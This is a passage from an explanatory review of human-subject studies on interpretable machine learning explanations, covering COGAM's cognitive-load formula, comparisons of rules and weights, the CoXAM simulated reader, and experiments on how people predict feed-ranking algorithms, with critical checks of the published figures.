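Here yⱼ is the actual price of house j, xᵢⱼ is its value on feature i, and fᵢ is the curve for that feature. The first part adds up the squared prediction errors, and the second part penalizes bending. The second derivative fᵢ″ measures how fast the slope of a curve changes, so a straight line has no penalty however steep it is. The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. When λ is low, the curves follow small fluctuations in the data. Raising it makes them smoother but usually makes the predictions less accurate.

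This penalty was not designed to measure a reader's effort. For that, Abdul and colleagues turned to psychological research on graphs, which found that people read a line as a trend until the trend reverses. They therefore split each curve at its peaks and troughs:

chunks in a curve = turning points + 1

A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points and three chunks. A curve that climbs steeply and then levels off has only one chunk, even though its bend increases the smoothness penalty.

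Features with a straight-line effect can appear in either of two forms. One is a line graph like the others. The other is a row in a lollipop chart, where a dot at the end of a stick shows the feature's weight, such as the number of dollars that each extra room adds. (The bars in a feature attribution chart usually show the weight multiplied by one house's value, so they change from house to house. The lollipops stay the same.) The total load of a page is then:

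load = curve chunks + α × straight-line graphs + β × lollipops

Effort is measured relative to reading one chunk of a curve, and α and β are the relative efforts of reading a straight-line graph and a lollipop. A dropped feature adds no effort because the researchers assume that readers don't look for it, although an estate agent who expected to see floor area might well look for it.

### Searching for a simpler model

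With 12 features, each of which can be curved, straight or absent, there are 531,441 possible combinations. COGAM avoids trying them all by using a greedy search, which ranks the features in advance and then works down the rankings:

1. It drops features in order of how little each one, taken alone, reveals about the price.
2. Among the features that remain, it straightens those whose relationship with the price is closest to a straight line.
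3. It fits curves for the rest and chooses a value of λ. Curves tend to become wigglier as other features disappear, because they make up for the lost accuracy, so the search raises the minimum λ as it goes.

The rankings determine which features go first, so the search only varies how many features it drops and how many it straightens, which leaves about 90 combinations. However, this shortcut may drop a feature too early if the feature predicts little alone but improves the model in combination with others.

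The method produces a collection of models rather than a single best one. To choose among them, the designer plots each model's load against its accuracy on houses outside its training data. Abdul and colleagues imagine a music service choosing a simple explanation for its song recommendations and a hospital accepting a more demanding one for greater accuracy.

They tried the search on four datasets, and the gains varied. On two of them, including the Boston housing prices they later used with participants, some models were about as accurate as the full GAM and imposed about as little load as the sparse linear model. On another, lower load meant lower accuracy. On house prices from Ames, Iowa, the sparse linear model was slightly more accurate than the GAM, so the extra curves did not improve accuracy.

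### From chunks to reading time

To find values for α and β, the researchers timed people as they studied a page of charts. There were 27 versions of the page, with 4, 8 or 12 features and different shares of curves, straight lines and lollipops. Participants knew that the page would disappear and that questions would follow. The analysis produced this formula:

log(reading time) = 0.039 × curve chunks + 0.071 × straight-line graphs + 0.048 × lollipops + other terms

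The other terms cover the reader's age, how accurately they recalled the charts, and a constant. Take a page with nine curve chunks and five linear features. If the linear features appear as line graphs, the charts contribute

9 × 0.039 + 5 × 0.071 = 0.706

and if they appear as lollipops, the total is

9 × 0.039 + 5 × 0.048 = 0.591

The difference is 0.115 on a logarithmic scale, but the text of the paper doesn't state the base. The page with line graphs takes 12% longer to read if the logarithm is natural (e^0.115 ≈ 1.12), or 30% longer if it is base 10.

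The curves in the study had about 3.4 chunks each, so going from a page with four curves to one with twelve adds about 27 chunks. If the logarithms are natural, the larger page takes about three times as long to read, which is what one would expect from three times as many charts. If they are base 10, it takes nearly twelve times as long. The 12% figure is therefore much more likely.

The published values of α and β are 1.83 and 0.686. If a curve chunk counts as 1, α should be 0.071 / 0.039, or about 1.82, which matches the published value, but β should be 0.048 / 0.039, or 1.23. The researchers seem to have divided by the wrong coefficient, since 0.686 is close to 0.048 / 0.071, the effort of a lollipop relative to a straight-line graph. For the example page, switching from line graphs to lollipops would lower the load from 18.1 to 15.2 with the corrected β and to 12.4 with the published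 one, which nearly doubles the apparent saving. Lollipops are quicker to read than straight-line graphs with either value, but with the corrected one, a lollipop takes slightly more effort than a gentle curve with one chunk, so straightening such a curve wouldn't save effort.

The figure of 0.039 per chunk is itself a composite. (The paper prints it next to the number of curves, but the derivation shows that it applies to chunks.) At first, the researchers estimated separate effects for the number of curves and the total number of chunks. Each extra curve lengthened the reading time, with a coefficient of 0.385. For a given number of curves, however, extra chunks went with *shorter* reading times, with a coefficient of −0.073. In these charts, the two numbers rose almost in step, which makes it hard to separate their effects, so the researchers merged them:

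0.385 × 0.293 − 0.073 ≈ 0.04

Here 0.293 is the number of curves per chunk. The calibration is decent evidence that removing a whole curve saves time, but it is no evidence that smoothing a curve that stays on the page does.

The charts, age and recall together explained 34% of the variation in the logarithm of reading time. The rest came from other factors, such as how thoroughly people studied the page. The formula can indicate which of two pages will take longer to read on average, but not how long a particular reader will need.

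Better evidence that turns in a curve take effort comes from a later experiment on single charts. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of 144 curves on a nine-point scale. The curves came from three kinds of GAM fitted to 20 real datasets, without labels or context. The number of turning points predicted the ratings better than the length of the line, the spacing of the turns or the other measures:

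rated effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + turning points)

A curve with 4 turning points has a predicted rating of 3.9, one with 6 has 4.4, and one with 50 has 7.1. Going from one turning point to two adds about 0.56 to the rating, while going from eleven to twelve adds only 0.11. Removing a few turns from a fairly simple curve therefore lowers the rating more than removing the same number from a jagged one.

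The formula explained 86.4% of the variation, against 85.7% for a separate count of visual chunks. This result mostly supports COGAM's way of counting chunks, although Kruschel and colleagues present it as a challenge to chunk counting. The gap is tiny, and COGAM already defines the number of chunks as one plus the number of turning points. The 86% isn't comparable with the 34% in the calibration because it describes average ratings from at least 12 people per curve, and averaging removes most of the differences between people.

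Ratings of effort don't measure whether people read the curves correctly. In a preliminary analysis, though, Kruschel and colleagues found that more people misread values on the curves that their formula predicted would take more effort. They suggest that engineers could check the predicted effort while developing a model, without recruiting readers each time.

### What readers remembered and what they could work out

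For the main comparison, Abdul and colleagues showed each participant an explanation of one model of Boston house prices, either a sparse linear model, a COGAM or a full GAM. They picked a COGAM with about the same accuracy as the GAM and about the same cognitive load as the linear model, to test the method under its best conditions. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how well COGAM works on data where no such model exists.

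Participants studied the page for as long as they liked, then moved to a page without the charts. There they rated the mental effort of reading the first page, redrew curves from memory and set the lollipops where they remembered them. The researchers turned each person's drawings into a small model and scored recall by how closely its predictions matched those of the original model. In a recognition test, participants matched unlabelled charts to feature names. They then answered counterfactual questions with the explanation back on screen, in the form "if this factor changes from a to b, by how much does the price change?"

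| Measure | Sparse linear model | COGAM | Full GAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Shorter | Shorter | Longest |
| Recall from memory | Better | Better | Worst |
| Recognition of charts | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Self-reported effort | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Counterfactual answers, charts visible | Least accurate | In between | Most accurate |

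People read the COGAM faster than the full GAM (p = 0.0043) and recalled it better (p < 0.0001). On both measures, it did about as well as the sparse linear model. One participant said some of the GAM's curves looked much like random noise. The recall test probably favoured the simpler explanations somewhat, because it's easier to put a dot back in roughly the right place than to redraw a curve with four bends.

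The order reversed when people had to use the explanation. With a curve, someone can read off the heights at two values and subtract. A lollipop gives only a multiplier, so the reader has to multiply, and one participant complained of having to do "a large portion of the math". Negative weights also confused people, since the dot moves further out as the effect becomes more negative.

Abdul and colleagues conclude that explanations with lower cognitive load help people form more accurate mental models. Their recall results support this, but their counterfactual results suggest the opposite. The two tests apply to different situations. A loan officer who can look at the charts when a customer asks what would change the decision would probably do better with the full curves. Someone who has to predict what a model will do without looking at the explanation would do better with the COGAM.

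It is unclear which explanation people found easiest to understand. In the reported test, the linear model and COGAM tied, and both ranked above the full GAM. But the heading of the same passage describes the linear model as surprisingly hard to understand compared with GAMs. According to the summary, people found the linear model the hardest to understand, both subjectively and objectively, but also found COGAM just as easy. These statements can't all be true, so the experiment doesn't support a claim that the linear model is easier or harder to understand than GAMs.

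Self-reported effort averaged 5.77 on a seven-point scale and did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers think people found every version demanding, which left little room at the top of the scale, and couldn't compare versions because each person saw only one. If so, a single effort rating is a poor way to detect overload in studies with this design. But it's also possible that the time saved didn't feel like much of a relief.

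### Who can read the charts

Most people who attempted these studies did not reach the studies' own charts. Abdul and colleagues first gave them a refresher on line and lollipop charts, then a test adapted from a standard assessment of visualization literacy. The test covered simple reading, comparing several charts, and working out what happens when more than one input changes. People needed 80% to continue. In the calibration study, 305 of 1,318 people passed the screening (23%). In the comparison, 398 of 1,858 passed (21%), though the reported group sizes of 130, 131 and 120 add up to only 381.

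Abdul and colleagues infer that most lay people aren't qualified enough to interpret such explanations. That may go too far, because some of the people who failed were probably rushing through a test that paid $2.50 for 30 to 40 minutes of work. But the researchers had recruited only experienced workers with good records, who had completed more than 5,000 tasks and had an approval rate above 97%. The pass rate also depends on the test. When Kruschel and colleagues required a perfect score on five questions about line charts, 57 of 83 people passed.

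Even by that more encouraging figure, nearly a third of the recruits couldn't reliably read a line chart. A bank that sends customers a page of GAM curves can't screen them first. We don't know how COGAM would work for the people who failed. They might gain more from it than the participants did, because they couldn't follow a full GAM at all, or they might gain nothing, because they couldn't read either version. The reading-time formula also describes only people who passed.

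For lay readers, Abdul and colleagues suggest simple text as an alternative, though it may be less accurate. The alien experiments show that text has drawbacks too, but they also excluded people who struggled with the practice questions. NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI* (2020), the university's public account of COGAM, reports the faster reading and better memory but omits the counterfactual result and the screening.

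### Do people want the simplest explanation?

People's ratings suggest that they would be disappointed if a designer chose the lowest possible level of load. Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, asked 280 people to rate explanations of credit decisions that mentioned one, two or three features. Some explanations gave the reasons for the decision, and others showed what would have changed it. The most complex type listed features that could have been different without changing the decision.

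Participants rated the one-feature explanations as understandable in fewer than 75% of answers, compared with more than 80% for those with two or three features. Two features did slightly better than three, and Liedeker and colleagues call two a sweet spot. Their test shows that at least one of the three lengths differs from the others, but it doesn't show that three features are worse than two. The ratings for detail differ more clearly. Participants found enough detail in about 35% of answers with one feature, 50% with two and 60% with three.

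The best length also depended on the type of explanation. Plain reasons became more understandable as features were added, while "even if" explanations became less so. The results are preliminary, and some don't fit together well. When the researchers grouped the same answers by type instead of length, only 70% to 75% were positive for each type.

Nobody in this experiment had to use an explanation, so we can't tell whether people understood the longer ones better or merely felt better informed. Still, both the ratings and the counterfactual results for COGAM indicate that removing detail can remove something readers want. A load formula doesn't measure that loss. The plot could reflect it only through accuracy, which here means how well the model predicts prices, not how useful the explanation is to its reader.

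### Putting the reader into the search

COGAM relies on a formula for effort that its designers chose in advance. Another approach is to measure readers during the search itself. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, had already proposed this before COGAM. They first train many different models and keep those that are accurate enough. People then use some of these models to predict outputs, and each model gets a score based on how quickly they respond:

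score = maximum allowed time − average response time

Testing every model on people would be too expensive, so a statistical model estimates the scores of untested models from their similarity to tested ones and picks the next one to try. When the researchers simulated this process, common stand-ins for readability, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree or the length of its paths, often led to different choices of model. The properties of models that people responded to fastest also seemed to differ between datasets, though the researchers describe these results only as trends. If they hold up, a load formula calibrated on Boston house prices may not work for other data, such as medical records.

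Lage and colleagues also cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. Speed would have been the wrong target for those doctors, and a search that rewards quick responses could produce a model that is quick to use because it leaves out what they care about. The researchers mention that the scoring rule could reward error detection instead. That would be closer to what the apartment buyers needed.

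Others have asked people for their opinions instead of measuring response times. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey about mathematical formulas, whose answers the researchers used to train a simple linear model of interpretability. Guiding a search for new formulas with that model gave significantly better results than just keeping the formulas short. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, went on to fit the search to a single user. During the search, the user gives feedback on the candidate models whose readability is most uncertain. This could help when a statistician can read a formula that a nurse can't, but it takes each user's time and depends on people knowing what they can read. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) instead simulates readers of rules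 and weights, which takes less of users' time.

COGAM simplifies a single explanation that the reader has to take in all at once, although people can learn a complicated subject in stages. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024), a later paper co-written by one of COGAM's developers, therefore starts with a short linear formula for typical houses and adds corrections for unusual ones. In its example, each bathroom adds $17,000 to the price of a smaller house. For a larger house, the reader adds another $51,000 per bathroom, perhaps because the fittings are more luxurious.

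The method keeps the number of corrections small. A formula with four features and a constant has five numbers, so separate formulas for small and large houses would give the reader ten numbers to remember. If only two of the five change for large houses, the incremental version needs seven. This version approximates a more complex model, so it can misrepresent what that model does. But it shows readers that large houses follow different rules, which a single simple formula for every house would hide.

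## Wine and mushrooms: whether rules or weights are easier to use

Incremental XAI handles large houses by correcting a formula's weights, whereas a decision tree can use a branch to separate them from small ones. Weights and rules are both common ways to explain a model that works on tables of data, and researchers have long disagreed about whether people use weights or rules better.

*Rules or Weights?*, co-written by one of COGAM's developers, traces the dispute to psychology. Early work found that adding up cues, even with equal weights, did well against people's informal rules. Later work showed that short, explicit rules could do about as well as regression when time or information was limited. Experiments on explainable AI have been just as inconsistent. In some prediction tasks, people were more precise and needed less effort with rules, but in a broader study, weights helped people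 predict the model's output more than rules did. When people had to say what would change the output, one experiment found no clear advantage for either form, while another, on editing text, found an advantage for weights. A large comparison favoured decision trees over logistic regression.

The researchers suspect that the results depend on the task and the data, so they compared the two forms on two tasks and two datasets.

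One dataset describes 61,068 mushrooms by physical features such as height and width, and the other describes 4,898 wines by chemical measurements such as alcohol and pH. The researchers trained a small neural network on each dataset, using six attributes to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous and wines as high or low quality. The networks classified 78.2% of the test mushrooms and 85.0% of the test wines correctly. Participants saw the classes only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", so they couldn't use what they already knew about poisonous mushrooms.

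The formulas and trees that participants saw were post-hoc explanations, fitted to imitate the network. The researchers chose cases on which each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so neither form was more accurate.

### One wine, two explanations

Suppose a wine has 10% alcohol, 0.5 grams per litre of acetic acid (which the researchers called "vinegar taint") and 0.6 grams per litre of sulphates. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The weights might be:

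score = 2 × alcohol − 20 × vinegar taint + 10 × sulphates − 18

A positive score means Type 2 and a negative one means Type 1. Alcohol adds 20, vinegar taint subtracts 10, sulphates add 6 and the constant subtracts 18. The total is −2, so the reader predicts Type 1. To change the prediction to Type 2, the reader has to raise the score by just over 2, and divides that amount by a feature's weight to find how much the feature must change. Alcohol would have to rise by just over one percentage point, or vinegar taint would have to fall by just over 0.1.

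A tree for the same wine might look like this:

- Is alcohol below 11%?
  - If yes, is vinegar taint below 0.4? Yes means Type 2, no means Type 1.
  - If no, are sulphates below 0.55? Yes means Type 1, no means Type 2.

The reader reaches Type 1 after two comparisons, with no arithmetic. Lowering vinegar taint below 0.4 would change the answer at the last question. Raising alcohol to 11% would also change it, but only because that leads to the question about sulphates, where the wine's level of 0.6 is high enough. With sulphates at 0.5, the wine would have stayed Type 1.

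### Seven ways of reading

To find out how people use the two forms, the researchers asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while working with both. They identified seven strategies.

| Strategy | Explanation | Task | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate calculation | Weights | Predict | Multiplies and adds roughly, often ignoring small contributions |
| Judging by eye | Weights | Predict | Remembers which way each attribute pushes and looks at whether its value is high or low |
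| Following the path | Rules | Predict | Compares one attribute after another with its threshold |
| Inverse calculation | Weights | Change | Works out how far the score is from zero and divides by a weight |
| Inverse judging by eye | Weights | Change | Moves an influential attribute until the answer seems likely to flip |
| Crossing a threshold | Rules | Change | Moves an attribute past the threshold at the top or bottom of the path |
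| Repeating a change | Either | Change | Does what seemed to work on an earlier case |

(The researchers call judging by eye "feature attribution", but here the reader estimates the contributions.)

Removing the explanation affected the strategies differently. One student, following a tree from memory, compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72. Another had forgotten every weight except the first, minus 500 for bruises on a mushroom. Students who judged by eye needed only the direction of each effect, so they could carry on much as before. Nobody attempted the inverse calculation from memory.

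### What 340 people got right

For the main study, the researchers recruited 340 people through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. They excluded another 300 who failed questions about the screen and the explanations, so the results describe people who had shown they could read the displays.

One group of participants received weights, another received rules, and a third, the hybrid group, received one or the other at random for each explained case. Everyone first predicted the network's output for 40 cases and learned the right answer after each. They then tried to change its output for 40 cases by moving one attribute as little as possible, without feedback. In both parts, the explanation was on screen for some cases and hidden for others. At 80 cases per participant, the total is 27,200 trials, although the paper gives 27,600.

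| Correct predictions | Wine | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Rules visible | 74.8% | 78.7% |
| Rules from memory | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| Weights visible | – | 65.6% |
| Weights from memory | 72.3% | – |

(Guessing would score 50%, and following either explanation exactly would score 90%. The researchers give the two missing figures only in a chart.)

On mushrooms, people who could see rules did much better than people who could see weights (p < 0.0001). On wine, people did better with weights, but for predictions the reported difference was significant only when they worked from memory (p < 0.005). Weights had a clearer advantage when people had to change the model's output for a wine, with success rates of 43.6% for weights and 26.8% for rules (p < 0.001). On mushrooms, the formats did not differ significantly in this task.

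Hiding the tree lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on wine and 15 on mushrooms. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, which the researchers take to mean that people internalize weights more easily. For mushrooms, though, people may have gained so little from seeing the weights that hiding them had little effect. The study also had no group that received feedback without an explanation, so it's unclear how much of the performance "from memory" came from remembering the explanation and how much from seeing the right answers.

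The researchers offer two reasons why rules did better on mushrooms. The relationships in the mushroom data are less linear, and the mushroom tree had two fewer end points than the wine tree. With only two datasets, the experiment can't show how much each difference mattered, so a bank couldn't use it to predict whether rules or weights would suit its loan data.

They also varied the length of the explanations, using trees with two or three levels and formulas with three or six weights. Length had no significant effect on accuracy. This fits the earlier finding that longer rule sets about aliens mainly made people slower rather than less accurate.

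Participants were worse at changing the output than at predicting it, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of reasoning backwards. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because guessing gets half the predictions right, whereas moving an attribute at random may rarely flip the output. The explanations also contributed to the failures. Success meant flipping the network's answer, so a participant could cross the tree's threshold exactly as shown and still fail because the network's own boundary lay elsewhere. The 90% agreement applied only to the original cases, before participants altered them. The instruction to change as little as possible also kept people close to the explanation's boundary, where even a small mismatch with the network could make them fail.

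### CoXAM, a simulated reader

To explain these results, the researchers built CoXAM (Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model), a program that imitates a person using either form of explanation. It has limited memory, takes time to reach an answer, and picks among the seven strategies.

CoXAM stores what it has read as cognitive chunks, which here are single facts such as "the weight for alcohol is 2" (COGAM's chunks were stretches of a curve). Each chunk has an activation that depends on how often and how recently the simulated reader has used it:

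activation = ln(Σ 1/√t) − mismatches + random noise

The sum runs over all earlier uses, and t is the time since each one. Mismatches are differences between the chunk and what the reader is trying to recall. Ignoring noise, suppose the simulated reader used the weight for alcohol twice, 4 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago. Its activation is ln(0.5 + 0.1), or about −0.5. A threshold used only once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.1), or about −2.3. If recall requires an activation of at least −1, the reader remembers the weight but has forgotten the threshold.

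A weight counts as one chunk. A tree has separate chunks for the attribute in each question, its threshold, each branch and each end point, which makes 16 for the small wine tree above. The reader also has to recall them in order, and can't follow the path if one is forgotten. This plausibly explains why people found trees harder to remember, but it follows largely from how the researchers divided a tree into chunks.

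For predictions, CoXAM uses a drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick choices between two answers. Evidence builds up over time, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a boundary and the person answers. With weights, the strength of the evidence is

|sum of the contributions| / sum of their sizes

For the invented wine, the contributions nearly cancel. If the constant counts as a contribution, the strength of the evidence is 2 / 54, or about 0.04, so the reader will be slow and often wrong. The strength would be 1 if all the contributions pointed the same way. With a tree, the evidence is stronger when the values are further from the thresholds. A reader who makes more effort sets the decision boundary further away, and so takes longer but makes fewer errors.

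To choose a strategy, CoXAM weighs the chance of a correct answer against the time it expects to spend:

V(s) = U(s) − γ × T(s)

Here V is the value of strategy s, U is the probability that it gives the right answer, T is the expected time, and γ (gamma) is the penalty for each second. Suppose calculating is right 80% of the time and takes 12 seconds, while judging by eye is right 74% of the time and takes 7. For a patient reader with γ = 0.005, calculating has a value of 0.74 and judging by eye 0.705, so she calculates. For a hurried reader with γ = 0.02, the values are 0.56 and 0.60, so he judges by eye. CoXAM learns what to expect from each strategy by trial and error, starting with practice on other datasets.

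On wine, the simulated readers mostly judged by eye, which was right 73% of the time. Calculation was right only 48% of the time, but CoXAM rarely calculated on wine, so this figure is a rough estimate. It is still odd that calculating did no better than guessing, since the full calculation would be right 90% of the time. On mushrooms, calculation did better than judging by eye, by 63% to 53%. The researchers say this is because the mushroom weights are smaller, which makes the arithmetic easier, but that is hard to reconcile with the student who remembered a weight of minus 500.

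With the explanation visible, the simulated readers took about 9 seconds to follow a tree and about 11 to use weights with either strategy. The researchers did not publish how long people took with each format. The simulated times depend on assumptions, such as one second for each item read and two for each mental calculation, so they aren't evidence that people read rules faster.

CoXAM is more informative about the failed attempts to change the network's answer for a wine. When its simulated readers could see the tree and moved an attribute across a threshold, they flipped the tree's answer 61% of the time but the network's only 33%. They did better when they moved the attribute well past the threshold. This suggests that many of the real participants' failures came from the tree's imperfect match with the network.

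### Could it replace a user test?

CoXAM's accuracy closely matched people's across the 12 combinations of dataset, format and visibility, with a correlation of 0.91 and a typical difference of about 1.8 percentage points. But the researchers had first fitted three settings (memory, noise and the penalty for time spent) to each participant's answers, so the match doesn't show how well CoXAM would predict the answers of new people.

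Individual answers were much harder to match. In every group, CoXAM fitted people's answers better than programs that copied the tree or the formula with some random errors, and better than one that ignored the explanation and answered by analogy with similar earlier cases. Its published scores imply that, on average, it gave the answer a person chose a probability of about 58% to 62%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

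A program with more adjustable settings can fit better just by being more flexible, so the researchers also used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each setting and gives better programs lower scores. CoXAM scored 49 to 52 on wine and 53 to 54 on mushrooms. A coin toss would score 55.5, so the gain on mushrooms was small. For people who read rules about mushrooms, the program that simply copied the tree scored 47, which was better than CoXAM.

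When people had to change the output, the correlation fell to 0.72 and the typical error rose to 5.5 points. In the main competing model, people pick attributes in proportion to their overall importance, as measured by SHAP. CoXAM fitted people's choices better in all six groups. But the published BIC scores for this task leave out the penalty for CoXAM's settings, and including it would make the two models' scores about equal.

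The researchers would use CoXAM to form hypotheses and catch likely failures before paying for a study, or to decide which reading strategy a tutorial should teach, but not to replace tests with people. Its strategies come from undergraduates who worked with two classes and six attributes, and it doesn't account for how the explanation looks on the screen or whether people trust it. The case for replacing user tests would be stronger if CoXAM predicted the results for a new dataset before anyone had collected answers.

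### Reading more than the explanation shows

An explanation can mislead people even when it matches the model perfectly. Xuan, Small and colleagues showed this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* by explaining logistic regressions and decision trees directly, rather than using them to approximate a neural network. The models estimated whether a person's risk of a chronic disease was high or low.

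Each of the 200 participants, all in the UK, saw four kinds of explanation for one type of model:

- a bar chart of how important each measurement was overall
- a map of how the prediction changed as two measurements varied
- a sentence giving changes that would have led to a low-risk result
- the model itself, as a formula or a tree

For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and one about something it left out. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and "cannot infer" was always correct for the second statement. The bar chart, for example, showed that a model relied heavily on body mass index (BMI), but not whether a higher BMI raised or lowered the risk.

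People correctly judged what the map showed 85% of the time, compared with 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the sentence and 50% for the model itself. They were much worse at recognizing what was missing. The sentence did best on this measure, but reached only 39%, where guessing would give 33%. Participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was the right answer for four. As in the school and housing experiment, people who saw trees tended to assume that the attribute at the top was the most important. They were also slightly worse at recognizing missing information than people who saw logistic regression.

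With the bar chart and the model itself, people who wrongly thought they could infer the missing information were significantly more confident than those who knew they couldn't. Xuan and colleagues conclude that easily understood explanations are also easier to over-interpret. Their evidence is a comparison of four explanations, each tested with its own statements, and some statements may have been harder to judge than others. People who understood more of what an explanation showed did not do significantly worse on what it left out. Some errors may also have come from general knowledge, because someone who knows that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes might answer "true" without misreading the chart.

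As a remedy, the researchers suggest pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps. A bank that tells an applicant which changes would have secured the loan could also show a chart of the factors that mattered most, so that the applicant doesn't assume the two are the same. The researchers didn't test such pairs, and a second explanation would give the applicant more to read.

### Carrying an explanation over to a second task

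People can also over-interpret an explanation by applying it to a different model. A doctor who has learned how one system estimates the risk of heart disease may assume that another uses the same weights for diabetes. Learning both sets of weights separately avoids that mistake but gives the doctor more to remember. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) instead teach the second set as a list of changes to the first.

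Suppose the weights for heart disease are 3 for BMI and 10 for chest pain, and those for diabetes are 3 and 2. (These numbers are invented too.) The reader keeps the weight for BMI and multiplies the one for chest pain by 0.2. The general formula is

new weights = A × old weights + b

where A is a grid of multipliers and b is a list of amounts to add. Incremental XAI is the case in which only b changes anything, as with the extra dollars per bathroom in a large house. A second task, such as diabetes, needs one multiplier for each weight. If the second model uses different attributes, each new weight can combine several old ones. In a simple case, a weight of 9 per degree Celsius becomes 5 per degree Fahrenheit. During training, a penalty keeps the number of changes small, so that readers have less to remember.

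Wang and colleagues tested the method with models of health risk and air pollution. They compared it with explaining only one model and with explaining the two separately. People who learned the changes gave the answers closest to the second model's, and they were best at recalling its weights and describing how the two models were related. They also had a higher cognitive load, so the method may be better for people who use both models regularly than for people who see the second one only once.

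The method works only with linear weights. Two formulas with the same attributes differ only in their numbers, but two trees may test different attributes in a different order, and those differences would be harder to describe as a short list of changes. This may be a reason to prefer weights when people have to learn several related models, even where a single tree is easier to read.

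## Social media feeds: when people can predict a complex model

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can predict complex models too. The designers of most of the explanations so far assumed that people can only predict simple models, so they used short formulas, small trees or simplified charts. A large language model that sorts posts into political and non-political has hundreds of billions of parameters, yet most people could guess its answers because they can make the same judgement themselves.

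The researchers therefore distinguish computational simplicity (how little calculation the machine does) from cognitive simplicity (how easily a person can picture its behaviour). A computer can count the odd digits in a post's statistics with almost no work, but few people would guess that a feed ranks posts that way.

### Three conditions

According to the theory, people form a mental model by noticing what the system responds to, combining these observations into an idea, and applying the idea to new cases. The algorithm has to meet one condition for each step.

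| Condition | What it requires | Example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | The idea comes readily to mind in this setting | Ranking by likes, which appear on every post | Ranking by the share of commas in a post's punctuation |
| Compact | People can treat the rule as one idea | "Engagement", which unites likes, views and retweets | Likes minus toxicity plus recency |
| Aligned | The algorithm applies the idea as the user would | Newest posts first | A classifier for "caring" posts that often gets them wrong |

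Whether an algorithm meets the conditions depends on the user. The difference between a crow and a raven is an idea available to a birdwatcher, but not to most other people. A First Amendment lawyer may see a rule based on federal hate speech law as one idea, while anyone else may see a long list of tests.

Popowski and colleagues claim that people can predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets all three conditions, however complicated its calculation is.

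### Guessing the rule behind a feed

To test this, they preregistered an experiment with 1,250 people in the United States and randomly assigned each person one of 25 ranking algorithms. Participants saw political posts from Twitter/X, each with its text, date and numbers of likes, replies, retweets and views. The feed started with six posts that the algorithm ranked very high and six that it ranked very low, and participants could add more. Nobody told them how the algorithm worked.

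Participants spent at least a minute with the feed, then answered 10 practice questions with feedback and 30 test questions without it. Each question showed two new posts, and they picked the one they thought the algorithm would rank higher. They earned ten cents for every correct answer above 15, so they had more reason to be careful than the people who priced apartments for a flat fee.

Someone who guesses gets half the answers right on average. One guesser could easily get 10 to 20 right out of 30, but each algorithm's average covers about 1,500 answers. The researchers made the choices as clear as they could by taking one post from the top eighth of the ranking and the other from the bottom eighth.

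They broke the availability condition by using features that readers rarely notice, such as commas or first-person pronouns. They broke compactness by combining measures in odd ways, as in one algorithm that subtracted 20 times the retweets from the likes and divided the result by the views. To create misaligned algorithms, they used weak classifiers, an unclear instruction to a language model, or random swaps in the ranking.

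| Conditions met | Algorithms | Examples | Estimated accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5 | Likes; newest first; severe toxicity; factual tone; writing quality | 89% (87–91%) |
| Available, aligned | 4 | Likes, retweets and views combined | 53% (47–60%) |
| Compact, aligned | 4 | First-person pronouns; commas; mentions of time | 58% (52–64%) |
| Available, compact | 4 | Likes with random swaps; "caring" | 58% (51–64%) |
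| Aligned only | 2 | Several grammatical features combined | 58% (49–66%) |
| Compact only | 2 | Pronouns with random swaps; winter | 53% (44–62%) |
| Available only | 2 | Several conservative values combined | 49% (41–58%) |
| None | 2 | Grammatical features with random swaps | 48% (39–57%) |

The paper reports an average accuracy of 85% for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the rest. The estimates in the table are approximate and come from the published regression coefficients and standard errors. They describe a participant of middling ability, so the first estimate is higher than the plain average.

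Meeting all three conditions multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 6.2 (95% interval about 2.6 to 15), on top of the effects of each condition and each pair of conditions. None of those individual or pairwise effects was significant. Together, the coefficients imply that the odds were about 9 times as high with all three conditions as with none, although the paper gives 6.2 for that comparison.

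The intervals account for variation between people but not between algorithms, and four of the groups contain only two algorithms each. The overall pattern is still hard to attribute to chance. The least predictable of the five qualifying algorithms scored 79.6%, while the most predictable of the other 20 scored 61.6%. If the labels were unrelated to predictability, the chance of those five having the five highest scores would be 1 in 53,130.

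Two of the five algorithms used GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, to rate the posts' writing quality or factual tone, and people predicted both correctly about 80% of the time or better. Fewer than 60% of predictions were correct when the algorithm simply counted first-person pronouns. GPT-4o also ranked posts by mentions of time, but people's accuracy for that algorithm was only slightly above 60%. People therefore predicted the same language model much better when it judged something they expected.

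### What people thought the algorithm was doing

Participants also described what they thought the rule was, and two researchers scored how well each description matched the actual rule. Only 133 people had a strong or complete match, and 125 of them had one of the five qualifying algorithms. (The paper reports this as 61% of the people with those algorithms, but 125 out of about 250 is 50%.) Participants had more trouble finding the rule than applying it. Those with a complete match answered 97.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 55% for those whose idea was completely wrong.

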